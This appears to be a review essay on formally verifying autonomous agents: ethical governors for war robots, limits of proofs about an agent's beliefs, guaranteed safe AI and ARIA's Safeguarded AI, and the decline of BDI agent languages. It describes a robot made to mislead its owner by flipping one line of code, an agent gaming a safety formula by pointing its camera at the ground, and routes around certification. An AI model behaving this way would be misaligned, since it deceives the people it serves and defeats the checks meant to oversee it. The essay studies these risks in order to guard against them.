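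All of these proofs concern whether a machine follows a given set of priorities. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) asks what properties an ethical machine should have, and treats the question as open. Some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and the paper argues that collecting the values of the people affected is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes an alternative, an "ethical Turing test" that compares the choices of a machine and an ethicist facing the same dilemma. This would reveal a reversed ranking that a proof of consistency would miss, but it covers only the dilemmas that somebody thinks to ask about.

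### Whether a governor amounts to ethics

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that ethical governors cannot provide effective control because the people they should restrain also design and operate them, which is a conflict of interest. Matthias contrasts them with the governor on a steam engine, which the owner wants to work because an engine that runs too fast is useless. An army that wants to destroy a target may not want its robot to refuse.

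The 2009 design gives this objection some support. Each rule can be switched on or off, partly so that operators can override it. The military also rates each target's importance, and that rating determines how much harm the governor will allow. The two-key permission prevents a single person from interfering with the laws of war, but the institution that holds both keys could still decide to do so.

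Matthias also argues that morality includes conscience and dissent, not just correcting deviations from an approved action. A person may refuse an order that every rule allows, which a governor has no means of doing. Matthias accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules, and warns that engineers could end up regulating the battlefield out of public view. In a 2012 interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias said autonomous war robots would be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

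Arkin answers that the governor has a narrower purpose. In the paper for UNODA, he writes that robots are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon, and that "autonomy" here means only that a human has delegated decisions to a programmed machine. The governor is supposed to enforce international humanitarian law, which states have already agreed on. Winfield makes a similarly limited claim for the consequence engine. His discussion in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes the suggestion that such a robot can take account of consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, without being able to choose the right action all things considered.

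This reply resolves the complaint about conscience, as long as nobody calls the machine a moral agent. "Ethical governor" is a poor name for a component that checks legal rules. But the reply does not address the conflict of interest, which would be just as serious for a purely legal governor.

### Whether programmers can code the laws of war

Other critics doubt that anyone can write the rules down. Arkin lists much of the difficulty in the UNODA paper: ethical codes are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for may be vague, and they often conflict in particular cases. Even the cemetery rule required someone to decide that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and what distance counts as "close". The governor applies those decisions consistently, but a lawyer might have decided differently.

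*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) constructs an artificial situation in which one of two choices is clearly better, but no algorithm can always work out which. Doing so would require solving the halting problem, which means determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and this has been proved impossible for any algorithm to do in general. A governor can avoid part of this problem by refusing any attack it cannot classify, but it will then block some lawful ones. Refusal doesn't help when inaction is also harmful, as it was for the rescue robot. In practice, though, vague legal terms and unreliable sensors are likely to cause trouble far more often than undecidable problems.

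Arkin's main defense is a comparison with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to behave better than people do in the same circumstances, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and it does not act from fear or revenge. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants and fewer than half agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

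These figures show that human conduct leaves room for improvement, but showing that a robot would do better would require testing both on the same task. Arkin's own list of "daunting problems" includes turning international law into a form machines can use, telling combatants from noncombatants, and assigning responsibility for what the robot does. The governor cannot work unless the first two are solved.

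### What one changed line can do

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) makes one of the most direct objections to ethical robots. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a robot that helps its owner in a shell game, where a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The robot can see the ball and points to the right cup when the owner is about to choose the wrong one.

One version used two Nao robots and two positions on the floor that served as buttons. One robot played the human and headed for a button without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew, and about once a second it considered five actions: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, then scored the result for the human (q_h) and for itself (q_r). Each score was higher the farther that robot would end up from the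 wrong button.

A single line of code determined which score the robot tried to maximize. The researchers changed only that line.

| Version | Score to maximize | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_r | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

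The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behavior. It used the same predictions as the ethical robot, including the prediction that the human would follow its advice, to make the human lose. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this danger is inherent in the approach, because a robot needs to understand what people want and how they will react in order to help them, and a manufacturer can use the same knowledge against them. They consider requiring the robot to authenticate its rules with a secure server before it can operate, but doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

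Formal verification can protect the public from mistakes and from tampering that happens before a robot is certified. The properties that AJPF proved for the consequence engine would fail for an engine with its priorities reversed, so a certifier who checked the installed program would detect the reversal. Verification would not stop a manufacturer who never submits the robot for certification, or someone who alters the program later. Somebody has to require the check and make sure that the robot runs the approved version, which supports the case for legislation.

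### From governors to readiness scores

In 2017 Arkin thought ethical autonomy was probably "a decade or two away" from use on the battlefield. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for ASIMOV, a program that aims to develop benchmarks rather than build governors. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the benchmarks would measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the program has two phases and lasts 24 months.

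Arkin works on one of the approaches with researchers from Penn State and the defense company Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes "autonomous readiness levels", which commanders and testers would consult before deploying a weapon. A weapon receives a score for each of the US military's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

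Each score has a number and sometimes a letter. The number measures compliance with the law. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means that it meets the minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum. The letters record abilities beyond what the law requires. An A, for example, means that the system tries to reduce civilian harm even when that harm would be lawful.

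To justify the scores, the researchers use an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a general claim to evidence. They break the top claim, that the weapon acts ethically, into claims about the five principles, then break those down until each is small enough to test. The evidence comes from simulating many variations of a mission. The final score combines the mission's difficulty, the weapon's capabilities as described in its design documents, and its behavior in the simulations. Their worked example is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, from the 2009 demonstration.

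The method addresses a weakness of the original governor, which had no measure of how well it would perform outside a few chosen scenarios. But it depends on sampling, so it can miss rare combinations of events. The researchers described the argument structure while it was still under development, and they gave no scores for any actual weapon. A single number for legal compliance could also hide the disagreements over interpretation that Arkin had listed earlier.

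The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the system under realistic conditions. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. The directive does not require an ethical governor or a mathematical proof, and it leaves the reviewers to judge how much evidence is enough.

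## What a proof about an agent's beliefs says about the world

A reviewer deciding whether to approve an autonomous machine wants to know whether it will hurt anyone. The Liverpool group's proofs concern what an agent believes and chooses, so the reviewer still has to get from the agent's beliefs to the world. Suppose a model checker has proved that the agent never believes it is in danger:

□¬B danger

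The reviewer would like to conclude that the agent never is in danger:

□¬danger

The missing step is a claim about the sensors, that whenever there is danger, the agent believes there is:

□(danger → B danger)

That step makes the argument valid. If the agent were ever in danger, it would believe that it was, and the checker has shown that it never believes this.

The first formula needs support too. A checker that supplies every combination of percepts will soon supply a warning of danger, and the formula fails. To prove it, researchers have to assume that the agent's actions work, so that a car which brakes in time doesn't then receive a collision warning. The result carries over to a real machine only if the model includes every situation the machine can meet, and it is useful only if `danger` covers what people are worried about. The inference therefore has four premises:

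1. Perception misses no danger.
2. Actions have their specified effects.
3. The abstraction covers every real case.
4. The property captures what people want.

For the 500-foot rule, Webster and colleagues included the premise about perception in their model of the aircraft. The Liverpool group's usual formula, □B¬danger, needs a slightly different premise: whenever the agent believes there is no danger, there is none. If a program treats an empty sensor reading as safe, one missed obstacle makes both premises false.

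### Missed dangers

A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector misses a visible obstacle in one frame out of 10,000, it misses 3.6 frames an hour on average when an obstacle is always in view. If the errors are independent, these misses are nearly harmless, because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. The chance of missing the obstacle for a given full second, or ten frames in a row, is then one in 10⁴⁰.

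Real errors cluster, because whatever causes them usually lasts longer than a frame. *Verifying autonomous systems* mentions a rescue robot whose sensors fail to detect a survivor buried under rubble. The rubble will still hide the survivor in the next frame. Low sun, a dirty lens or an obstacle unlike any in the detector's training data can also cause a run of missed frames. A detector that works perfectly for 100 hours except for one blackout of 36 seconds also misses one frame in 10,000. During that blackout, a car at 30 meters per second travels more than a kilometer. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of risk without knowing how long the failures last.

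Backup sensors raise a similar problem. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n, they fail together at most once in n². Two detectors like the one above, if independent, would miss the same frame about once in 2,800 hours. But if one miss in ten has a cause, such as fog, that also blinds the second detector, both would miss the same frame about once in three hours.

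Engineers can measure such rates, but only for the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a good record. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the record may no longer apply.

Model checking the agent will not find any of these failures, because an agent that drives on when it perceives no obstacle has behaved correctly. Fisher and colleagues accept this and do not count the robot that leaves the buried survivor behind as incorrect.

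### Actions that stop working

The satellite study shows how much a result can depend on assumptions about what an agent's actions do. Fisher and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite would eventually settle on its path, which the agent's program alone can't guarantee. They assumed that whenever the agent used its planning procedure to move to the path, it would eventually believe it was there, and that whenever it ran its maintenance procedure, it would continue to believe this. Control engineers can support such assumptions with their own mathematics. From these two assumptions, the checker proved that the agent would eventually reach a point after which it always believed it was on the path.

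The researchers then allowed for thruster faults that the agent could not repair, and proved a weaker property:

◇(□B on_path ∨ B informed(ground, problem))

Eventually, the agent either believes from then on that it is on the path, or believes it has told ground control about a problem. Unlike the first result, this result covers a satellite with a broken thruster, but it leaves people on the ground to fix the problem.

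An assumption about an action may also be true at launch but false after years of radiation and wear. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes an agent that looks for such changes. The agent keeps a "self-model" listing each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can start, and its postconditions, the changes the action should bring about. An action begins as "functional", becomes "suspect" if it is failing, and becomes "deprecated" after repeated failures.

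Their example is a Mars rover that has to drive from waypoint A to waypoint B, collect a rock and take it to waypoint C for analysis. Suppose that something now blocks the usual route to B:

1. The rover compares what it perceives with the postconditions of the move, which include limits on time and energy. It detects a failure when the move exceeds a limit.
2. If the failure looks like an isolated one, the rover tries again.
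3. If the failure persists, the rover deprecates the action, and a planning program looks for a replacement, such as a different route.
4. If the replacement would take too much time or energy, a learning algorithm produces a new description of the action.
5. The planner patches the plan with the new description, and AJPF can check the patched plan before the rover uses it.

Stringer and colleagues present this as a research program, and some of it needs more work. Their monitoring algorithm marks an action as failed as soon as its postconditions do not match what the agent perceives. Taken literally, this rule would mark a rover's move to B as failed while the rover was still on its way, so the conditions would have to be ones that can hold during the move, like limits on time and energy. The agent also judges its actions only by the reports it receives, and the design assumes that every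 report is correct. A rover with a faulty position sensor might deprecate a move that works or keep one that doesn't.

The learning step is harder to justify because nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms. Stringer and colleagues say the system may be unsuitable where learning from failure is unsafe, as with drones, and that a controlled stop would be safer in such cases. They also hope to identify when a changed plan needs no new check, which would matter on a rover because AJPF can take a long time to run. A proof that relied only on the old action's effects should still hold if the new action achieves all of them, but the plan needs a new check if the action achieves only some.

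### What the symbols leave out

An abstraction covers every real case if everything that can happen to the machine has a counterpart in the model. The Liverpool method largely achieves this by giving the agent every combination of its percepts, including ones nobody expects. The extra cases don't invalidate a proof that something never happens, because the real runs are still among those the checker explores.

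The proof covers only combinations of symbols that a programmer chose in advance. The vehicle in Louise Dennis's example perceives only `obstacle` and `path`. If a flooded road registers as a path, the model contains no run in which the vehicle drives into water. Researchers also exclude cases when they simplify a model to save computation. The cruise-control study left out the case of a driver pressing both pedals at once, and the first physical model of the unmanned aircraft let it turn instantly.

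We cannot use a sensor or simulator to check whether a property captures what people want. Regulators expect an unmanned aircraft to be equivalent to a manned one, and Fisher and colleagues concede that "human equivalence" is difficult to specify. They started from the Rules of the Air because these already describe how a good pilot should behave.

General-purpose AI has no such rulebook. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends in complicated ways on many facts about the world. An engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, much as the Liverpool group does with its agents. Somebody would then have to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult when the model is a black box. A BDI agent stores its beliefs under labels, so they are easy to read, but the programmer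 still has to make sure the label `harmful` applies to the right things.

Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A proxy for harm may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system optimizes for the proxy. For example, an agent could satisfy "never believes it is in danger" by pointing its camera at the ground. A BDI agent would do so only if a programmer had written such a plan, but a system that searches for ways to satisfy the formula might find the plan on its own.

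Language models can now translate plain-language requirements into logic, which saves labor but adds a new source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that these translations are usually well formed but much less often correct in meaning. If the meaning is wrong, a checker would prove the wrong formula, and the developer might not notice.

### Decisions, not outcomes

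The Liverpool researchers offer guarantees that are, in the words of Dennis and colleagues, "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for this limit. No model of the real world is exact, and people also judge one another by what they decide given what they know. On this view, someone who considers all the information they have and competently chooses the safest option has behaved safely, even if it turns out badly. Likewise, a robot that causes harm because of an inaccurate belief is "innocent", while one that knew of the danger and went ahead is not.

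They therefore separate the question of whether an autonomous system chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of whether those beliefs are accurate. Their own work addresses the first question.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, makes a good case that the boundaries of a proof are the conditions under which it means anything, so they should not count as weaknesses. For example, an engineer can read the rescue-robot proof's list of assumptions and see that a jammed wheel would invalidate the result. The satellite software and the fuel readings also showed that errors in choices are real.

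The comparison with people is less convincing. Aviation authorities test pilots' eyesight and flying skill, the human counterparts of perception and action, and don't license them on good intentions alone. A hand-written agent was also never very likely to choose harm knowingly, except through a programming mistake. A robot acting on a wrong belief can injure someone just as badly, and for many machines that is probably the greater danger.

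Stating an assumption is useful only if somebody then tests it. Suppose tests and reviews gave 99% confidence in each of the four premises for a mission. The probability that all four hold would be between 96% and 99%, depending on how the failures are related. A flawless proof cannot raise that probability, and in practice nobody knows the probability that a property captures what people want.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives criteria for formal evidence, including sound proofs, traceable assumptions and a match between the verified model and the implemented system. The Liverpool work meets these criteria well for the agent, since AJPF runs the program itself and most of the assumptions are documented. Its evidence is weak on whether the agent's symbols match the world, which the studies largely assumed. Researchers can reasonably leave that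 question to others, but a manufacturer that calls the whole machine "verified" when nobody has checked this is evading the question.

### Putting the world into the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, instead want guarantees about outcomes, so they verify an AI system against an explicit model of the world. They call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. It has three components, and they rank possible versions of each by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

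| Component | What it is | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physics |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A complete encoding of everything people might want |
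| Verifier | A method of showing that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. It can apply to an AI system that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that the system's outputs meet the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because, without one, a proof can relate a system's inputs only to its outputs, not to what happens afterward. The Liverpool proofs have this limitation. The highest level on the scale of world models is to use no model and prove that a property holds in every possible world. Checking an agent against every combination of percepts is close to that, but very few useful statements about harm are true in every possible world.

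With a world model, the premises about perception, actions and abstraction all become part of one premise, that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest taking its possible errors into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and there are ten steps a second, the guarantee for one hour is less than 3%. The machine may be far safer than this, because many errors in a model are harmless, but a 3% guarantee is of little use. A 99% guarantee for the hour would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 3.6 million steps.

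For a learned model, someone would also have to determine ε. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a symbolic version of it for verification, and cites research in which the abstraction's error can be measured. As with the obstacle detector, a measured error may not hold in unfamiliar conditions.

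### What critics say about the world model

Most of the criticism concerns whether anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even if they did, a prover would need more accurate data about initial conditions than anyone could realistically collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, since the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

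Dickson also thought the approach promised failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that it doesn't, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. That corrects Dickson's description, but a limit on probability still depends on the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model and gave three answers. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

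The last answer is correct, and the Liverpool group also uses it to defend its own method. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker because an AI system might predict well using a model that no person can audit. The system also needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome.

Human behavior is probably the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviors for each person and proving safety for all of them. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone would do this for an AI system that can exploit human psychology, or write a specification that forbids such exploitation. Almost no useful advice can be proven safe if the set includes people who would do anything the AI suggests, but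 the proof doesn't cover those people if the set excludes them. The proposal has no general answer, although it may work where people interact with a system in a few fixed ways.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is trying to apply this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for such uses.

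ARIA has since canceled the part of the program that would have developed specialized AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for the canceled work into tools for mathematical modeling and proof.

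It then dropped a planned second phase of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The first-phase projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will still finish. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical advisor. In the program's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

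ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's theory teams are defining languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates, according to its *Funded projects* page.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice for a method that depends on an accurate model, because engineers can describe a program's inputs and outputs far more exactly than a patient or a crowd. The change also means that the program will provide less evidence on whether a useful guarantee can extend to physical and social systems, the question its critics raised. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

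Ammann expects AI agents to produce most of the proofs, which would leave people to examine the specifications and assumptions. Anyone relying on a proof would also need good reason to think that it applies to the system they are using. This can be difficult even for software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

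## Why the research program lost influence

Few people who build autonomous agents today write the agent's decisions as rules, and fewer still prove anything about them. The usual explanation is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which may explain why BDI languages did not catch on after 2012. Such networks began to win image-recognition contests that year, and agents built on language models spread from 2023. But BDI languages had not spread far beyond the researchers who designed them even before 2012, and deep learning can't have caused that.

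### Adoption before deep learning

Junger and Dignum (2008), in *Survey on the current practice of MAS application and deployment*, asked the subscribers of an agents mailing list what they had built, for which fields and with which tools, and received 25 responses. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact.) Dignum and Dignum (2010), in *Designing agent systems*, concluded from the survey that few agent systems were really built for industry.

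Winikoff (2012), in *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems*, went through the answers to see which tools people had used.

| Agent platform | Projects |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| JADE or Jadex | 5 |
| JACK | 1 |
| Brahms | 1 |
| Others, including in-house platforms | 8 |

JACK is a commercial BDI platform, and Winikoff also counts Brahms as a platform for agents that reason about goals. The five projects in the second row are ambiguous because the survey combined JADE, which mainly handles messages between agents, with Jadex, which adds BDI reasoning to it. Between 8% and 28% of projects therefore used a platform for agents that reason about goals. Nobody reported using Jason, one of the best-known BDI languages.

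Winikoff warns that the 25 responses may not be representative. Of the respondents, 84% were academics and 64% were in the European Union. Recruiting through an agents mailing list probably made adoption look higher than it was, since subscribers are more likely than other programmers to use agent tools.

Winikoff also examined the field's main conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). None of the seven full papers on applications in 2012 used an agent programming language. Most applications at the conference dealt with coordination, such as using game theory to schedule coast guard patrols, and did not need agents with goals. Companies made up seven of the conference's 14 sponsors in 2007 and none of its 14 in 2012. Winikoff points out that the decline began with the financial crisis, so it may not show a loss of interest in agents. Only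 14 of the 655 people registered in 2012 had a company email address, though this undercounts company attendees from countries where companies don't use ".com".

He presented these figures in August 2012, about two months before the image-recognition result that made deep learning famous.

Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer published the largest survey in 2014, using cases collected mostly in 2012. Logan, in *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, reports that they found 152 applications, of which 46 were mature. Only 10% of the mature ones, or four or five systems, clearly used a BDI platform, and all of those used JACK. Müller and Fischer note that the true figure could be higher because their call for participation emphasized multi-agent topics, some applications used more than one platform, and information was missing for others. They concluded that agent technology was in real use, mostly in niches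 such as logistics, telecommunications and aerospace.

These surveys measured the use of agent tools such as JACK, whether or not developers had proved anything about the resulting agents. The market for verified agents was therefore even smaller.

### What the languages left to the programmer

Logan looks for the cause in the languages themselves. Following Bratman, he holds that an intelligent agent has to weigh its possible goals, current intentions and available plans against one another. For example, a taxi agent might turn down a fare to the suburbs because it expects more passengers in the center of town. A BDI agent's plans can refer to its current beliefs, but the languages gave programmers little help with choices like this.

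Logan finds that nearly all BDI languages share only two features. They select a prepared plan according to an event and the agent's current beliefs, and they offer some support for trying another plan when one fails. An agent that relies on these alone accepts every new goal for which it has a plan, assumes that its plans never interfere with one another, and keeps each goal until it has tried every plan for it. In a shorter paper, *Future Directions in Agent Programming*, Logan lists what the programmer still has to write from scratch, including:

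- which plan to adopt if several apply
- which intention to work on next
- what to do when two intentions conflict
- how to tell whether a plan is making progress
- when to give up a goal
- how to account for costs, time and limited resources

A small example of the first problem is the vehicle that followed a path into an obstacle because its programmer had listed that plan first. Jason lets developers replace such defaults, but they have to write the replacement in Java. Logan concludes that programmers had to use conventional methods for the hardest parts of building an agent, so they had little reason to learn an unfamiliar language for the rest.

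Meanwhile, planners became faster, so an agent could increasingly work out a new plan when it needed one. In 1987, Georgeff and Lansky had argued for using a library of prepared plans because conventional planners were unsuitable where an agent must often replan. Logan estimates that computing power had since grown by a factor of about 100,000. By 2012, the best planners could solve more than half of the problems from an international competition in under a tenth of a second.

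Mainstream programmers had also adopted reactive programming, in which a program consists of queries over a stream of events. Such a query can express much of what a BDI plan's trigger and guard do, and can run in microseconds. By 2013 the standard model curriculum for computer science included the technique.

A paper from a company that sold BDI software reported that the software raised developers' productivity by an average of 350%. Winikoff is skeptical of the figure because the company was describing its own product and he knew of no later study. Logan adds that the time needed to learn the BDI style could cancel out any time saved.

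### Other explanations from the same period

Some researchers thought agent programming languages only needed time, since object-oriented programming had taken nearly twenty years to reach mainstream use. Logan replies that object-oriented programming spread because of new applications, such as graphical interfaces, that were hard to write in older languages. Engineers were already building the equivalent applications for agents, such as autonomous vehicles, without agent languages.

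Koen Hindriks, who developed the BDI language GOAL, recommended better tools, easier integration of other AI techniques, and more attention to speed and testing. Logan accepts that poor tools contributed but doubts they were the main reason. Early tools for C++ were much worse than those for C, but programmers switched because C++ made certain programs easier to write.

Winikoff wanted the community to stop designing agent programming languages and work on how agents interact, because real applications needed that more. Logan thinks this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers may have concentrated on coordination because the languages gave them so little help in building an intelligent agent.

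Winikoff's other explanation was a lack of assurance. Agents that adapt can surprise their developers, and customers want to know that a system will behave reasonably in every situation. He called for work on proofs, model checking, testing and safety cases. He also warned that specifications could fail to express what people want. A requirement that something "eventually" happens sets no deadline, and it is too strong if circumstances make it impossible, as when a delivery agent finds that a key bridge has closed. Logan considers the concern valid but leaves it aside because his paper is about languages.

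By 2012 the Liverpool group had a working model checker for BDI agents that could verify at least small programs. It did not win over industry, which suggests that verification was not enough by itself, since a customer first has to want the agent.

Logan's diagnosis fits the surveys best because it explains why even people in the field rarely used BDI languages. The evidence is indirect, though, because the surveys recorded which tools people used but not why they had rejected the others.

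If he is right, the research program faced a difficult choice, because the restrictions that Rao and Georgeff had put on their working agents also made the programs easier to check. Logan wants agents that can do much more. His group's scheduler simulates random samples of the agent's possible futures and uses them to choose a plan and the order in which to carry out steps from different plans. It needs only a few milliseconds per decision, and the programmer doesn't have to anticipate conflicts. But a model checker would have to explore every order that the scheduler might choose. AJPF already took hours on some agents with far fewer options, so making BDI languages more attractive to developers would probably have made the agents harder to verify.

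### What learned systems took over

The threats Logan describes do not include neural networks. Neural networks took over tasks at different levels of the machine, and rule-based agents had handled only some of those tasks.

Before 2012, engineers usually designed by hand the features that an image recognition program looked for, such as edges and their directions, and trained a fairly simple classifier to use them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead trained a large network to learn its own features from 1.2 million labeled photographs. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

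Deep learning's success in image recognition displaced hand-designed features, not BDI agents, which had always relied on other components to interpret images. Better perception should have made the agents more useful.

In driving, learning did come to be used for decisions. *Junior* (Montemerlo et al., 2008) describes Stanford's entry in the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA's race for driverless cars. A hand-written state machine with about a dozen states chose what the car did. One state made it wait if another car went out of turn at a four-way stop. The engineers did not use a BDI language, which supports Logan's point about where the new applications were going.

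In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski and colleagues (2016) trained a network to steer directly from camera images, using less than 100 hours of human driving. The network could follow a road without being explicitly trained to recognize lane markings. Its task did not include choosing a route or changing lanes.

Deciding what to do in traffic was harder to learn. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the driverless-car company Waymo, gave their network the output of an existing perception system and left the steering and pedals to an existing controller, so the network had roughly the same role as the Liverpool group's rational agent. They report that imitating 30 million examples of human driving was not enough. They had to add artificial examples in which the car drifted off course or collided, so that the network could learn to recover and to avoid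 crashes.

Tesla later went much further with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024. The release notes describe a single network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. When such a car handles something badly, engineers can collect examples and retrain the network instead of writing a new rule and working out how it interacts with all the others. The number of lines measures the labor this replaced but doesn't measure safety.

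In the 1990s, TacAir-Soar flew simulated military missions using more than 5,000 rules. In August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials. Pope and colleagues (2021) of Lockheed Martin, whose program came second, write in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* that the teams' approaches ranged from rule-based systems to fully learned ones. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, used deep reinforcement learning. Heron's program then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

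Heron's program was better at split-second maneuvering and aiming, which are hard to write as rules. The contest tested little else. Each program received the opponent's exact position and had only a gun, and the trials required none of the teamwork or variety of missions that TacAir-Soar had handled. Heron's program also favored head-on gun attacks. Air Force training rules forbid these because of the risk of collision, but the simulation did not penalize them in the same way. DARPA later moved learned pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, where such rules mattered.

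**Language-model agents.** The last tasks that learned systems took over were the ones BDI languages were designed for, interpreting a goal and finding steps to achieve it. In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues had a language model alternate between writing down its reasoning and taking an action. They tested it in a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. With only one or two worked examples in its instructions, the model had a success rate 34 percentage points higher than that of a system trained on demonstrations. By the spring of 2023, programmers were sharing tools such as AutoGPT, which ran a model in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in.

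A BDI agent with no applicable plan does nothing or asks for help. A language model can usually propose something, even for a request that no programmer anticipated. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), though otherwise critical of the new field, calls this a leap beyond a BDI agent "that only knows a fixed library of plans". This advantage is also why nobody can list a language-model agent's possible decisions in advance.

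Until then, learning had mostly replaced hand-designed vision, state machines and conventional control code. BDI languages did not have a large market, and deep learning kept them from gaining the one their developers had hoped for.

### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

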